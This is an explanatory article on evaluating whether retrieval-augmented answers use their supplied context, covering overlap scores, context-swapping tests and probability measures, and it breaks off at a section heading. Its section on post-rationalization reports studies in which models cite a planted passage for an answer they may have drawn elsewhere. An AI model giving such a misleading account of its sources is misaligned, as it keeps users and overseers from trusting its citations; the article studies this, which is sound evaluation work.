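# Measuring whether a generated answer uses its supplied context: overlap scores, probability contrasts and backward perplexity

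## What it means for an answer to use its context

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People often give it a question along with a source text, such as a contract, a product manual or a handful of search results. The answer may come from the source text or from what the model learned in training, and a fluent answer looks much the same either way. Evaluators have devised several kinds of score to tell the two apart.

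Here, q is the question, c is the context (the source text supplied with the question, either by a search or by the user) and a is the answer. The generator is the model that writes a. Its parametric knowledge is what it can state from training alone, named after the model's parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models often ignore context that conflicts with their parametric knowledge, and that when and how they use context is still poorly understood.

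Much of the practical interest comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design that Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced and named in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). A retriever searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, and a generator writes the answer with those passages as context. The operator can update the collection without retraining the model.

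Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that a retrieval-augmented system can score well on a test because the model already had the knowledge or because its answer depended on the retrieved passages. To credit retrieval with a gain in correctness on a given question, they require evidence that the model could not have answered correctly without the passages and that the passages changed its answer.

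### A running example

Neither the bridge nor the engineer in this example exists. The question is "When was the Halden bridge built, and by whom?" The context is a single sentence: "The Halden bridge was built in 1911 by the engineer Ruth Okoro from local granite." Three answers to compare:

- Answer A: "The Halden bridge was built in 1911 by Ruth Okoro, using granite."
- Answer B: "The Halden bridge was built in the 1920s by an engineer using steel and local labour."
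- Answer C: "In 1911 the engineer Ruth Okoro refused to use granite for the bridge."

### Support, relevance, correctness and context use

An answer is supported if the context backs what it says, relevant if it addresses the question, and correct if what it says is true. It uses its context if the generator would have written something different with another context or with none.

If the context is true, answer A is supported, relevant and correct, while answer B is relevant but gets the date wrong and doesn't name the builder. Answer C takes most of its words from the context, but contradicts it and answers neither half of the question. Yet C almost certainly uses the context, because a model could not have learned from its training text that an engineer called Ruth Okoro had anything to do with this bridge. The same reasoning applies to A. B's wording doesn't show whether it uses the context,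 because "engineer" and "local" do occur in the context, but a model might well produce them for any bridge.

That shortcut works only because the facts are invented. With real questions, a reader who has q, c and a can judge support and relevance by reading them, and can check correctness against other sources. But reading alone seldom shows whether the answer used the context, because that depends on how the answer was produced.

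Support has the most careful definitions. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a statement s as supported by a source P if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". A statement can pass this test without matching the source's wording. In their example, the statement is that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out, and the source gives only his date of birth, February 1943, and the album's release, November 1968. The reader has to work out his age from the two dates, but the source still supports the statement. The statement can also depend on the conversation for its meaning. If a system replies "he was 25 years old", the reader first works out from the conversation who "he" is and which moment the question concerned, then applies the test to the completed sentence.

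The context can also support only part of an answer. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for scoring RAG systems, uses a language model to split the answer into statements and check each against the context, then reports the share that passes. Answer B makes roughly four statements (the 1920s, an engineer, steel, local labour), and the context supports one of them, so B would score about 0.25. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factuality benchmarks from Google, uses a stricter rule under which a single unsupported claim fails the whole response, so B would score zero.

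Many papers call support "groundedness" or, like Es and colleagues, "faithfulness". *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation "faithful" only if the cited document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. Its term for support is "correctness". A reader who misses this difference will mistake evidence about one property for evidence about the other.

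### How the four come apart

Support without relevance is easy to produce, which is a practical problem for anyone who scores support alone. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response says that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The financial report in the context fully supports this response, but the response gives the user no specific reasons. A generator could get a high support score by writing only sentences like this, so the benchmark uses judge models to disqualify responses that don't address the request. Answer B is the reverse case, relevant but unsupported. Relevance as Es and colleagues define it ignores whether the answer is true but penalises incompleteness, so B would lose some of its relevance score for not naming the builder.

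The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that an answer can be faithful to retrieved context that is incorrect. If the sentence about the bridge had misprinted 1911 as 1811, an answer that repeated 1811 would be relevant, use the context and be supported by it, but it would be wrong. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of their test because they consider judging a source's quality a separate job.

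In ordinary use, systems sometimes answer correctly even when their context doesn't contain the answer. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. It correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which none of the retrieved documents contained the answer, where a system that can only copy a span from the documents would have scored zero. This figure probably reflects both recall of parametric knowledge and inference from the documents, since Lewis and colleagues also observe that a document can hold clues to an answer without stating it.

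Scores on two FACTS benchmarks suggest that how well a model answers from memory is only loosely related to how well it answers from a supplied document. One tests short factual questions with no context and no search; the other tests long responses based only on a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on the first and 36.2% on the second, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 62.1%. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gap between one model's two scores means little, but the models' ranking reverses from one test to the other.

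The most important distinction here is between whether a source supports an answer and whether the model used that source. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) make this distinction in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A source corroborates an output if it backs what the output says, regardless of which model wrote the output. A source contributes to an output if the output, or the model's error on it, would have been different without that source. The paper is mainly about training data, where removing a source means training the model again. When the source is in the context, the same comparison takes one more run of the generator.

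Wallat and colleagues give the standard simple example. A user asks for the capital of Germany, the context includes a document saying it is Berlin, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then cited a document that matched, which they call post-rationalization. The output is the same either way, so any score computed from its text alone is also the same.

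To test whether post-rationalization happens, Wallat and colleagues ran Command R+, a model trained for RAG, on Natural Questions. They took statements averaging a few tokens from its answers, added them to the end of documents that did not otherwise support them, and ran the model again. When the statement reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time if it had previously identified that document as relevant but not cited it. For random documents, the figure was 12%.

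Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added runs with nothing planted. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan copied four words of the model's sentence onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, with the Ledger article still in the context. This happened for 14.0% and 14.8% of cited sentences on two sets of questions about Wikipedia material, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set built from web text. These rates cannot be compared directly with the 57%, because the models differ and Khan and Bhuyan counted every rerun, including those in which the planted words did not reappear in the answer.

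The word "post-rationalization" may overstate what this proves. Khan and Bhuyan concede that the doctored passage does contain the words after the planting, so a model instructed to answer from the passages might cite it for that reason. The Ledger article was also in the context throughout, and the model could have read the answer there and then cited the wrong passage. The experiments give good reason to distrust citations as a record of what the generator used, but they do not show that the answers came from memory.

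Context use can also do harm. The generator in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) was right 83.7% of the time with no context, and about six percentage points less often with the passages its retriever found. It named Colin Kaepernick's team without context, but replied that it lacked the information when given context. Given three true but off-topic passages and an instruction to answer only from the context, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. The no-context runs had to drop that instruction, so the context was not the only thing that changed. The off-topic passages contained nothing to draw on, yet they altered the output. The causal definition given above counts this as context use, although hardly anyone would say that the answers drew on the source.

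The definition can also miss context use. If the generator would have answered "Berlin" without the context, deleting the context doesn't change the answer, so a deletion test detects no context use even if the generator copied the word from the document. Changing the document to name another city is more informative, but Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that a generator that had relied on the document might then answer "Berlin" from memory. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence that the generator ignored the document than a changed answer is that it used the document.

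### Tokens, probabilities and perplexity

Some measurements avoid rerunning the generator and work from probabilities instead. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes: a short word, a piece of a longer one, a punctuation mark. At each step the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These are conditional probabilities, meaning that they depend on the text so far, and P(x | y) stands for the probability of x given y. The probability of a whole answer with tokens a₁ to aₙ is the product of the steps:

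P(a | q, c) = P(a₁ | q, c) × P(a₂ | q, c, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, c, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so in practice one takes the natural logarithm of each factor, its log-probability, and adds. A log-probability is zero for a token that was certain to come and grows more negative as the token becomes less likely. Longer answers collect more negative terms whatever they say, which makes raw sums a poor basis for comparing answers of different lengths. Perplexity deals with this by averaging over the tokens and then undoing the logarithm:

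perplexity(a | q, c) = exp( −(1/n) × ln P(a | q, c) )

Suppose the fragment "by Ruth Okoro" is three tokens long, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4 (chosen for easy arithmetic). The product is 1/64. The log-probabilities are about −0.693, −2.079 and −1.386, which add up to −4.159 and average −1.386. The perplexity is exp(1.386), or 4, the same as if the model had chosen evenly among four tokens at each step. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, and the minimum is 1, when the model gives every token a probability of 1.

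A model can rely on its context more for some tokens of an answer than for others. Lewis and colleagues had their system write quiz clues about Ernest Hemingway and tracked how much weight each retrieved document carried at each token. A document that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* had a high weight at the word "Sun". After the first token of the title, the weights evened out, which suggested that no particular document was needed to finish it. To check this, they gave the words "The Sun" to a version of the generator without retrieval, and it completed the title. In that clue, the context seems to have determined which book to name, and parametric knowledge supplied the rest of the title.

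The model whose probabilities go into such a calculation is the scorer, and it need not be the generator. Any language model can take a text that another model wrote and assign a probability to each token in turn. *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses BLOOM-560m to score responses from three generators, GPT2, DoHA and T5. A separate scorer is often necessary because some commercial models do not expose their token probabilities. However, if the scorer never learned a fact that the context supplies, the context will greatly raise the probability it assigns to that fact. The generator may have learned the fact in training, in which case the score reflects a gap in the scorer's knowledge more than the generator's behaviour.

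Evaluators have four main kinds of measurement. The noun-overlap score is the share of an answer's nouns, names and numbers that occur in the context but not in the question. Interventions remove the context, replace it with unrelated text or contradict it, then compare the new answer with the original. Forward contrasts compare the answer's probability with and without the context. Backward perplexity measures how predictable the question is to a scorer given the answer.

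## Counting the context's nouns in the answer

An answer that draws on a source text usually repeats some of its names, dates and technical terms, so counting them is one direct way to look for context use. This requires only the question, the context and the answer, not token probabilities or a second run of the generator.

Early versions of this count come from research on chatbots that discuss a document. For *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (2018), researchers had crowd workers chat about a document and counted the words in each message that also occurred in the current section of it. They left out stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") and any word from the previous three messages. In one set-up, messages averaged about 13 words, of which 0.78 met these conditions. In the other, stretches of conversation averaging 117 words contained 5.84 such words. Only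 about one word in twenty counted as coming from the document, even though the workers were there to talk about it, so a low count is poor evidence that a writer ignored the source.

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) used a stricter count, the noun-overlap score, to test whether their system relied on the passages it retrieved.

### Computing the score

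1. Run a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, over the question, the context and the answer.
2. Keep the nouns, proper nouns (names) and numbers, and discard everything else.
3. Reduce each remaining word to its base form, or lemma, so that "bridges" matches "bridge".
4. Count the answer's remaining words that occur in the context but not in the question.
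5. Divide by the number of all the answer's remaining words, including those that also occur in the question.

As a formula:

noun-overlap score = (nouns, names and numbers in a that occur in c but not in q) / (all nouns, names and numbers in a)

The count has to exclude stopwords because almost any two English texts share them. When Krishna and colleagues counted every word, 38.8% of the words in their system's answers also occurred in paragraphs picked at random from Wikipedia. When they counted only nouns, names and numbers and left out the question's words, the figure fell to 11.9%.

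Step 4 excludes the question's words because finding them in an answer isn't evidence that the answer used the context. Retrieved passages will probably contain the question's terms, and the generator can copy those terms from the question. For example, the reply "I don't know when the Halden bridge was built" has two nouns, "Halden" and "bridge", and both occur in the context. If question words counted as matches, this reply would score 2/2 without telling the user anything from the context. With the exclusion, it scores 0/2.

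For the three answers about the Halden bridge, the score comes out as follows:

| Answer | Nouns, names and numbers | In the context but not in the question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Halden, bridge, 1911, Ruth, Okoro, granite | 1911, Ruth, Okoro, granite | 4/6 |
| B | Halden, bridge, 1920s, engineer, steel, labour | engineer | 1/6 |
| C | 1911, engineer, Ruth, Okoro, granite, bridge | 1911, engineer, Ruth, Okoro, granite | 5/6 |

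B also shares "local" with the context, but step 2 removes it because it is an adjective. If question words counted, B's score would rise to 3/6 just for naming the bridge.

Answer C, which says that the engineer refused to use granite, gets the highest score although it contradicts the context, because the contradiction is in the verb "refused" and step 2 discards verbs. C scores higher than A because A repeats "Halden bridge" from the question, and both words increase A's denominator. Dividing by only the words that are not in the question would give A 4/4 and C 5/5, so they would tie, but C would still have a perfect score.

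The score is plainly wrong about C as a measure of support. It does better as a measure of context use, because the invented names in C almost certainly came from the context. Real names could also have come from training, and an experiment by Krishna and colleagues shows how much this matters.

### The ELI5 experiment

In 2021, Krishna and colleagues' system held first place on a public leaderboard for ELI5, a collection of questions and paragraph-long answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. A typical question asks how jellyfish function without brains. For each question, the retriever picked seven Wikipedia paragraphs. The generator was a Routing Transformer with 486 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards. It had already been trained to predict text from books published before 1919, and Krishna and colleagues then trained it on ELI5 answers with the retrieved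 paragraphs in its context.

To test whether the retrieved paragraphs mattered, they ran a random-document control. They left the trained system unchanged, replaced the retrieved paragraphs with random ones from Wikipedia, and had the generator answer again. Roy's (2021) summary for Google Research, *Progress and Challenges in Long-Form Open-Domain Question Answering*, describes the control as training on random paragraphs, but their paper is clear that the swap came after training. This matters because a generator trained only on random paragraphs would probably have learned to ignore them.

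They then compared both sets of answers with the paragraphs the retriever had originally found. The generator had these paragraphs in its context in only one of the two runs. They also scored answers written by Reddit users for comparison.

| Measure | Retrieved paragraphs in context | Random paragraphs in context | Human-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun-overlap score, retrieved paragraphs | 34.4% | 31.7% | 28.8% |
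| Noun-overlap score, random paragraphs | 11.9% | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| Single words found in retrieved paragraphs | 52.3% | 51.2% | 54.1% |
| Single words found in random paragraphs | 38.8% | 38.5% | 40.2% |
| Two-word sequences found in retrieved paragraphs | 9.0% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Two-word sequences found in random paragraphs | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| ROUGE-L | 24.42 | 24.20 | – |

ROUGE-L, in the last row, scores an answer by the longest series of words it shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference answer.

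Only about 3 points of the 34.4% overlap depended on having the retrieved paragraphs in the context, since the answers scored 31.7% when the generator had never had them. The random paragraphs suggest where the rest comes from. About 12 points arise with any Wikipedia text. Roughly 20 more arise because the answer and the retrieved paragraphs are about the same topic. For example, a text about jellyfish will mention tentacles whether or not its author has just read about them.

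Poor retrieval doesn't explain the result. Human annotators had marked which Wikipedia articles support the reference answers, and the retriever found at least one of them for only about 23% of questions. The generator could have been right to ignore the retrieved paragraphs on the rest, so Krishna and colleagues repeated the comparison on that 23% alone. The share of the answer's single words found in the retrieved paragraphs was 54.4% when the generator had the paragraphs and 52.5% when it didn't, and ROUGE-L was slightly higher without them (23.91 against 23.74).

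#### Human judgements and the correlation with quality

Krishna and colleagues also showed volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, a question with two answers in random order and asked which answered it better. The volunteers preferred the answer from the run with retrieved paragraphs 78 times and the answer from the random run 64 times, and called 51 pairs a tie. For a second version of the system, which chose tokens from a wider range of candidates, they preferred the random run's answer 63 times and the other answer 52 times, with 54 ties. If the volunteers had chosen at random in every pair they didn't call a tie, each gap would have been at least this large more than a quarter of the time.

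The test could detect a large difference. When the same volunteers compared the system's answer with the longest human-written one, they preferred the system's 29 times and the human's 138 times. But they reported that they often didn't know enough about the topic to judge whether an answer was correct, so the result is better evidence that the two runs were equally relevant and readable than that they were equally accurate.

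Across questions, the rank correlation between an answer's word overlap with the retrieved paragraphs and its quality was 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. On the questions where retrieval had succeeded, it was 0.13. Krishna and colleagues take this as support for their view that the answers are not grounded in the paragraphs. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they measured quality with ROUGE-L, which the same paper shows is a poor measure of ELI5 answers. Copying out the question five times scored 20.0, more than the 16.1 of a published retrieval-augmented system. The longest human answers scored 21.2, below the 24.4 of the system that volunteers liked far less. Such a measure might fail to correlate with overlap even if the generator had relied heavily on its sources. For the same reason, the near-identical ROUGE-L scores of the two runs add little to the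 noun counts and the human preferences.

#### Why the paragraphs made so little difference

Krishna and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the reference answers, written by Reddit users, diverge from the sources. These answers had a noun-overlap score of only 28.8% with the retrieved paragraphs, lower than that of answers generated without those paragraphs. A generator that learns to imitate the reference answers gets little help from the paragraphs in its context and may learn to ignore them.

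The training questions also overlap with the validation questions (those held back for testing). Krishna and colleagues retrieved the seven most similar training questions for each of 300 validation questions and had crowd workers compare them. For 81% of the validation questions, at least one training question was a paraphrase, and all 300 had a training question on a similar topic. Agreement between the workers was only fair, and an automatic classifier found paraphrases for just 43.6% of the validation set, though it missed many genuine ones. In one case, the system was asked how to protect electronics from solar flares, with random paragraphs as its context, and it suggested a Faraday cage. A model pretrained on novels would probably not have produced that answer without the ELI5 training questions on the same subject.

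If answers remembered from training were the main reason, the system should have done noticeably better on questions with a paraphrase in the training set. By the classifier's labels, ROUGE-L was only slightly higher with a paraphrase (24.6) than without (24.2). By the crowd workers' labels, it was slightly lower with a paraphrase (24.3) than without (24.8), although only 53 questions had no paraphrase. Because ROUGE-L is a weak measure of answer quality on this dataset, these results don't refute the explanation, but the paper doesn't establish it either.

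Other systems probably had the same problem. On the same leaderboard, the generator BART scored 20.6 on ROUGE-L without retrieval, while two systems that combined it with a retriever scored 17.4 and 14.1. The leaderboard's combined score could not reveal the problem because it rewarded good retrieval and good answers without checking whether the answers used the retrieved text. Krishna and colleagues point out that a team could have submitted an unrelated retriever and generator and still scored well.

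#### Reading the score against a control

A noun-overlap score means very little on its own, but its difference from a control score means more. Suppose a generator writes answer A with the sentence about the Halden bridge in its context, and answer B with an unrelated paragraph in place of that sentence. Overlap with the original sentence falls from 4/6 for A to 1/6 for B, and this drop is much better evidence of context use than the 4/6 alone. Krishna and colleagues recommend that all research on long-form question answering report such control runs.

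A small difference is harder to interpret. Krishna and colleagues write that their system does not actually use the documents it retrieves, a slightly stronger claim than their figures support. They compared single words, two-word sequences and nouns for both versions of the system. The six comparisons share the same answers, so they are not independent, but in all of them the overlap was a little higher when the generator had the retrieved paragraphs. Retrieval also lowered the generator's perplexity a little, from 18.1 to 17.8. These results fit a small amount of context use at least as well as none. The control run would also miss any facts that the generator took from the paragraphs but could have recalled without them.

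The result is dated. It covers one small generator and one dataset with a serious flaw, and provides little evidence about how current systems treat their context. *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (2023) found that relevant documents changed the answers of GPT-3.5 and Alpaca more than random ones did, and newer experiments swap the context in more informative ways.

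### Knowledge F1, K-Precision and Novel-F1

Several other scores count shared words and differ mainly in which words they count and what they divide by. Let m be the number of words that the answer and the context have in common, |a| the number of words in the answer and |c| the number in the context. Precision is m/|a|, the share of the answer that occurs in the context. Recall is m/|c|, the share of the context that occurs in the answer. F1 combines the two:

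F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2m / (|a| + |c|)

Knowledge F1 is this quantity with the "gold passage" as the context. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) uses it on recorded conversations in which one person could look things up in Wikipedia. For each of that person's replies, the dataset records the gold passage, the one the reply was based on. Knowledge F1 measures how much a model's reply overlaps with that passage, even if the model retrieved different ones.

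Their results include a control, because they also scored a version of the model without retrieval. On Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations about general topics, that version reached a Knowledge F1 of 17.7, compared with 26.0 with retrieval and 61.2 with the gold passage in the context. The human replies scored 35.9. The model with the gold passage therefore repeated far more of its wording than the people who had written their replies from it. But the model without the passage still reached about half the human score, so here too the difference from the control is more informative than the score itself.

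Shuster and colleagues conclude that their models use the knowledge appropriately. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the gap between 17.7 and 61.2 is good evidence for this. The evidence is much weaker on a second set of conversations, about films, where the model scored 6.6 without retrieval, 8.2 with it, and 8.6 with the gold passage. The human replies in that set scored 5.2, lower than the model with no passage.

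F1 has an awkward property when the context is long. Counting every word, answer A has 12 words, the context has 15, and they share 11, so F1 is 22/27, or 0.81. If the context ran on for another 135 words about the river, F1 would drop to 22/162, or 0.14, although the answer and the sentence behind it had not changed. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) makes this point in general terms. An answer can be a small part of a passage and still be entirely grounded in it, so a score that also demands recall is unsuitable. The paper proposes K-Precision, which keeps only the first half of the calculation:

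K-Precision = m / |a|

For answer A this is 11/12, or 0.92, however long the context is. But K-Precision does not measure what an answer leaves out. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) shows how much a high-precision model can omit, using scores that check claims instead of words. The model with the highest precision in that study, Grok 4.3, had 0.89 of its claims supported but covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts, and it ranked last when coverage was also counted. A generator could likewise raise its K-Precision by saying less.

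Neither score removes stopwords or question words. Novel-F1, from Paranjape, Khattab and colleagues (2021), in *Hindsight*, removes both:

Novel-F1 = F1 after deleting common words and words from the input, from the answer and the context alike

For Wizard of Wikipedia, the common words are the 121 most frequent ones, which make up half of all the words in the training conversations. The input is the conversation so far or, in question answering, the question.

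Paranjape and colleagues justify these deletions with a small experiment. They measured the F1 overlap between the human-written reply and the replies their models generated from each of the top eight retrieved passages, excluding the gold passage. The overlap was close to 15 for every model and every rank of passage. The best models reached about 19, so a generator could get about 80% of the best score without the right passage, probably by ignoring whatever passage it had. Deleting common words reduced the overlap from 15 to 8, and also deleting words from the input reduced it to 4.

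This experiment measured overlap with the human reply, and Paranjape and colleagues applied its lesson to overlap with the passage. A lower floor is an improvement only if the scores of good answers don't fall by as much, and there is some evidence that they don't. Paranjape and colleagues compared two ways of training a retriever and generator together, one of which aimed to make the generator rely more on its passages. On Wizard of Wikipedia, that method raised the answer's plain F1 with the top retrieved passage from 18.63 to 21.34, or about 15%, and Novel-F1 from 17.46 to 20.78, or 19%. On a set of web search questions, both measures rose by about 4%, so the deletions made no visible difference there.

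Applied to the Halden bridge, the four scores rank the answers differently:

| Answer | Noun-overlap score | K-Precision | F1 with the context | Novel-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (supported) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| B (mostly unsupported) | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| C (contradicts the context) | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

Here K-Precision and F1 count every word, including "the". Novel-F1 uses the common words from *Hindsight* and leaves out articles. K-Precision and F1 give B decent scores because it shares "was built in" and "by" with the context. The two scores that delete common and question words rank B clearly last, but they also rank C first. K-Precision and F1 rank A above C, but only because A happens to follow the wording of the context's sentence more closely. They would score "The Halden bridge was built in 1811 by Ruth Okoro, using granite" as high as many correct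 answers, since only one word has changed.

The case for deleting question words is clearer when measuring context use than when measuring support. If the context supports a statement about the Halden bridge, the words "Halden bridge" are part of the supported statement, even though they also appear in the question. In the paper that introduced K-Precision, a version with question words removed agreed slightly less well with human labels of support than the plain version did.

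### Missed paraphrases and chance matches

All these scores compare words, so they don't count paraphrases. "A stone crossing, put up three years before the First World War" is a fair description of a granite bridge from 1911, but its noun-overlap score is zero. Reducing words to their base forms helps with plurals, but it doesn't connect "stone" with "granite", or "four" with "4".

The share of an answer's content words that also occur in its context depends on the kind of text. Jafari, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Nash Equilibrium Text*, measured this share for human reference answers. It was 97.4% for CLAPNQ, a set of long answers to search queries, and 98.9% for a selection of longer answers from CoQA, a set of conversations about passages. It was only 49.3% for PubMedQA, where the context is a biomedical abstract without its conclusion and the reference answer is the conclusion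 the scientists wrote. These conclusions rest on the evidence in the abstract, yet about half of their content words are new. A generator that reasoned from the abstract exactly as the scientists did would score far lower than one that copied sentences from a CLAPNQ passage, so it makes no sense to compare scores across datasets or set one threshold for all of them.

Rewording also makes a fall in the score hard to interpret. Shuster and colleagues tried three sizes of the chatbot BlenderBot with the same retrieval method, and Knowledge F1 fell from 23.9 for the smallest to 23.2 and then 20.2 for the largest. They suggest that the largest model might be relying on its fluency at the expense of the retrieved knowledge. It might equally have used the passages as much as the smaller models did, but reworded them. Telling these explanations apart would take a control run for each size.

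Comparing meanings instead of exact words catches some missed paraphrases but also produces more false matches. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a precision score of this kind. A language model turns each word of the answer and the source into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in its sentence. The score depends on how close the embeddings of the answer's words are to those of the source's words. "Stone" can then earn partial credit for "granite", but "1811" is likely to earn partial credit for "1911" too. If a generator ignores the source but writes about the right topic, its answer will also look more similar to the source than it would under exact matching.

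False matches are fairly common even with exact words. The documentation for Relari, a toolkit for evaluating language-model applications, illustrates a per-sentence version of the precision score. In the example's context, William Shakespeare is the author of *Romeo and Juliet*. The first sentence of the answer is that he wrote it, and the second is that he is born in Ireland. The first scores 0.875 rather than 1 because "wrote" is not in the context. The second scores 0.2 because its only match is the word "is". The toolkit counts a sentence as faithful if it scores at least 0.5, so it classifies both sentences correctly here.

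A threshold doesn't help when a false statement takes most of its words from the source. In an example from the paper on K-Precision, the context gave a dragonfly's average cruising speed as about 10 miles per hour. GPT-3.5 answered 10 to 15, in a sentence that otherwise followed the passage closely. Annotators marked the answer as only partially supported, and found that such answers generally kept the passage's wording but changed a few details.

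Chance matches also become more likely as the context grows, because a noun counts as a match if it occurs anywhere in the context. The ELI5 system had seven paragraphs of up to 288 tokens each, so each noun in an answer could match anywhere in up to about 2,000 tokens. When the context is a single sentence, as in the bridge example, an accidental match is unlikely, so a high score is stronger evidence that the answer used the context. When the context is a whole report or a long list of search results, many nouns in an answer written from memory will also appear in it, and only a control run can show how many.

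## Removing, replacing or contradicting the context

The random-document control made the noun-overlap score interpretable, and changing the context can also test context use without counting words. In this interventional test, an evaluator keeps the question fixed, changes the context, has the generator answer again and compares the answers. The test follows directly from the definition of context use, but it is hard to show why an answer changed or stayed the same.

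There are four common ways to change the context:

| New context | For the Halden bridge | What the rerun can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The question alone | What the generator answers from parametric knowledge | An instruction to answer from the context makes no sense, so the prompt has to change too |
| Unrelated text | A paragraph about jellyfish | Whether any text at all would have led to the same answer | The generator may decline to answer or get distracted |
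| The original without its key passage | A long history of the bridge, minus the sentence about 1911 | Whether the answer depended on that passage | Another passage, or memory, may supply the same fact |
| The original with an altered fact | "Built in 1937" instead of "built in 1911" | Whether the answer follows the context on that fact | A clumsy edit can give the generator reason to distrust the passage |

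### Running without the context

A run without context is most useful for sorting questions by whether the generator can answer them from memory. If it can, a correct answer with the context is little evidence that it used the context. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, sorted questions this way for four small models: SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. A question was "known" to a model if the model answered it correctly without context, and "unknown" otherwise. For the largest model, 18.5% of the questions were known.

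Each model then answered again, once with passages from an ordinary retriever and once with "oracle" passages, chosen because they contain the correct answer. Pandey's collection had an oracle passage for 756 of the 1,000 questions. The percentages of correct answers on those 756 were:

| Model | Unknown, retrieved | Unknown, oracle | Known, retrieved | Known, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360M (11 known questions) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
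| 1.5B | 4.6 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| 3B | 6.2 | 12.8 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| 7B | 8.0 | 14.6 | 48.8 | 58.4 |

Even when the supplied passage contained the answer, the 7B model correctly answered only about one in seven unknown questions, and it wrongly answered 41.6% of the questions it had answered correctly from memory. Llama 3.1 8B was tested only in a smaller experiment without oracle passages, where retrieval lowered its score from 24.0% to about 17%.

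Pandey used automatic rules to sort all 2,588 wrong answers from the oracle runs into categories. The most common was "irrelevant generation", meaning text with no meaningful overlap with the passage. For example, when asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the 3B model replied that it is a large body of water. Irrelevant generation made up all of the 360M model's failures and 61% of the 7B model's. Another 24% of the 7B model's failures were refusals.

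Pandey concludes that in irrelevant generation the model ignores the context completely, but the results on the known questions make this hard to accept as a general explanation. A model that ignored its passages should have repeated the answers it gave without them, and the models no longer gave many of those answers. The passages, or the prompt that came with them, changed the output without supplying the right answer.

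The table probably also makes the models look worse than they were. Pandey counted only exact matches, so the 3B model's reply that the Eiffel Tower was constructed between 1887 and 1889 for the World's Fair was marked wrong because the expected answer was "1889". Accepting partial and wordy answers would raise the 7B model's 14.6% to about 21%. Oracle passages also only have to contain the answer's words, and some mention them incidentally. But Pandey found that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of these passages changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

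Accuracy on the known questions starts at 100% by construction, so any instability in a model's answers counts as a loss, just as it counts as a gain on the unknown questions. The change in overall accuracy avoids this problem. For the 7B model, oracle passages raised it by 4.2 points, and ordinary retrieved passages lowered it by about 3.

### Replacing the context with unrelated text

Replacing the context with unrelated text has an advantage over leaving it empty, because the prompt can keep its format and instruction. But the instruction can then determine the result, as it did in the context-tampering study *In RAG We Trust?*, where Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer all 147 times it was given off-topic passages.

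The model got 77.6% of its answers right with retrieved passages, but it did even better from memory. Its prompt told it to say when the context did not contain enough information, and it did so when given off-topic passages. The gap in accuracy between retrieved and off-topic passages therefore doesn't prove that the correct answers came from the retrieved passages. The passages determined whether the model answered at all, but once it had one on the right topic, it could still have taken the answer from memory.

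Other generators react differently to the same kind of text. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took questions that models had answered consistently from memory and asked them again with a single irrelevant passage. ChatGPT kept its earlier answer 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time. Llama 2 7B kept its answer 6.3% of the time, almost never chose "uncertain", and gave an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time. The two models would score about the same on a test that recorded only whether the answer changed.

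### Deleting a passage the answer needs

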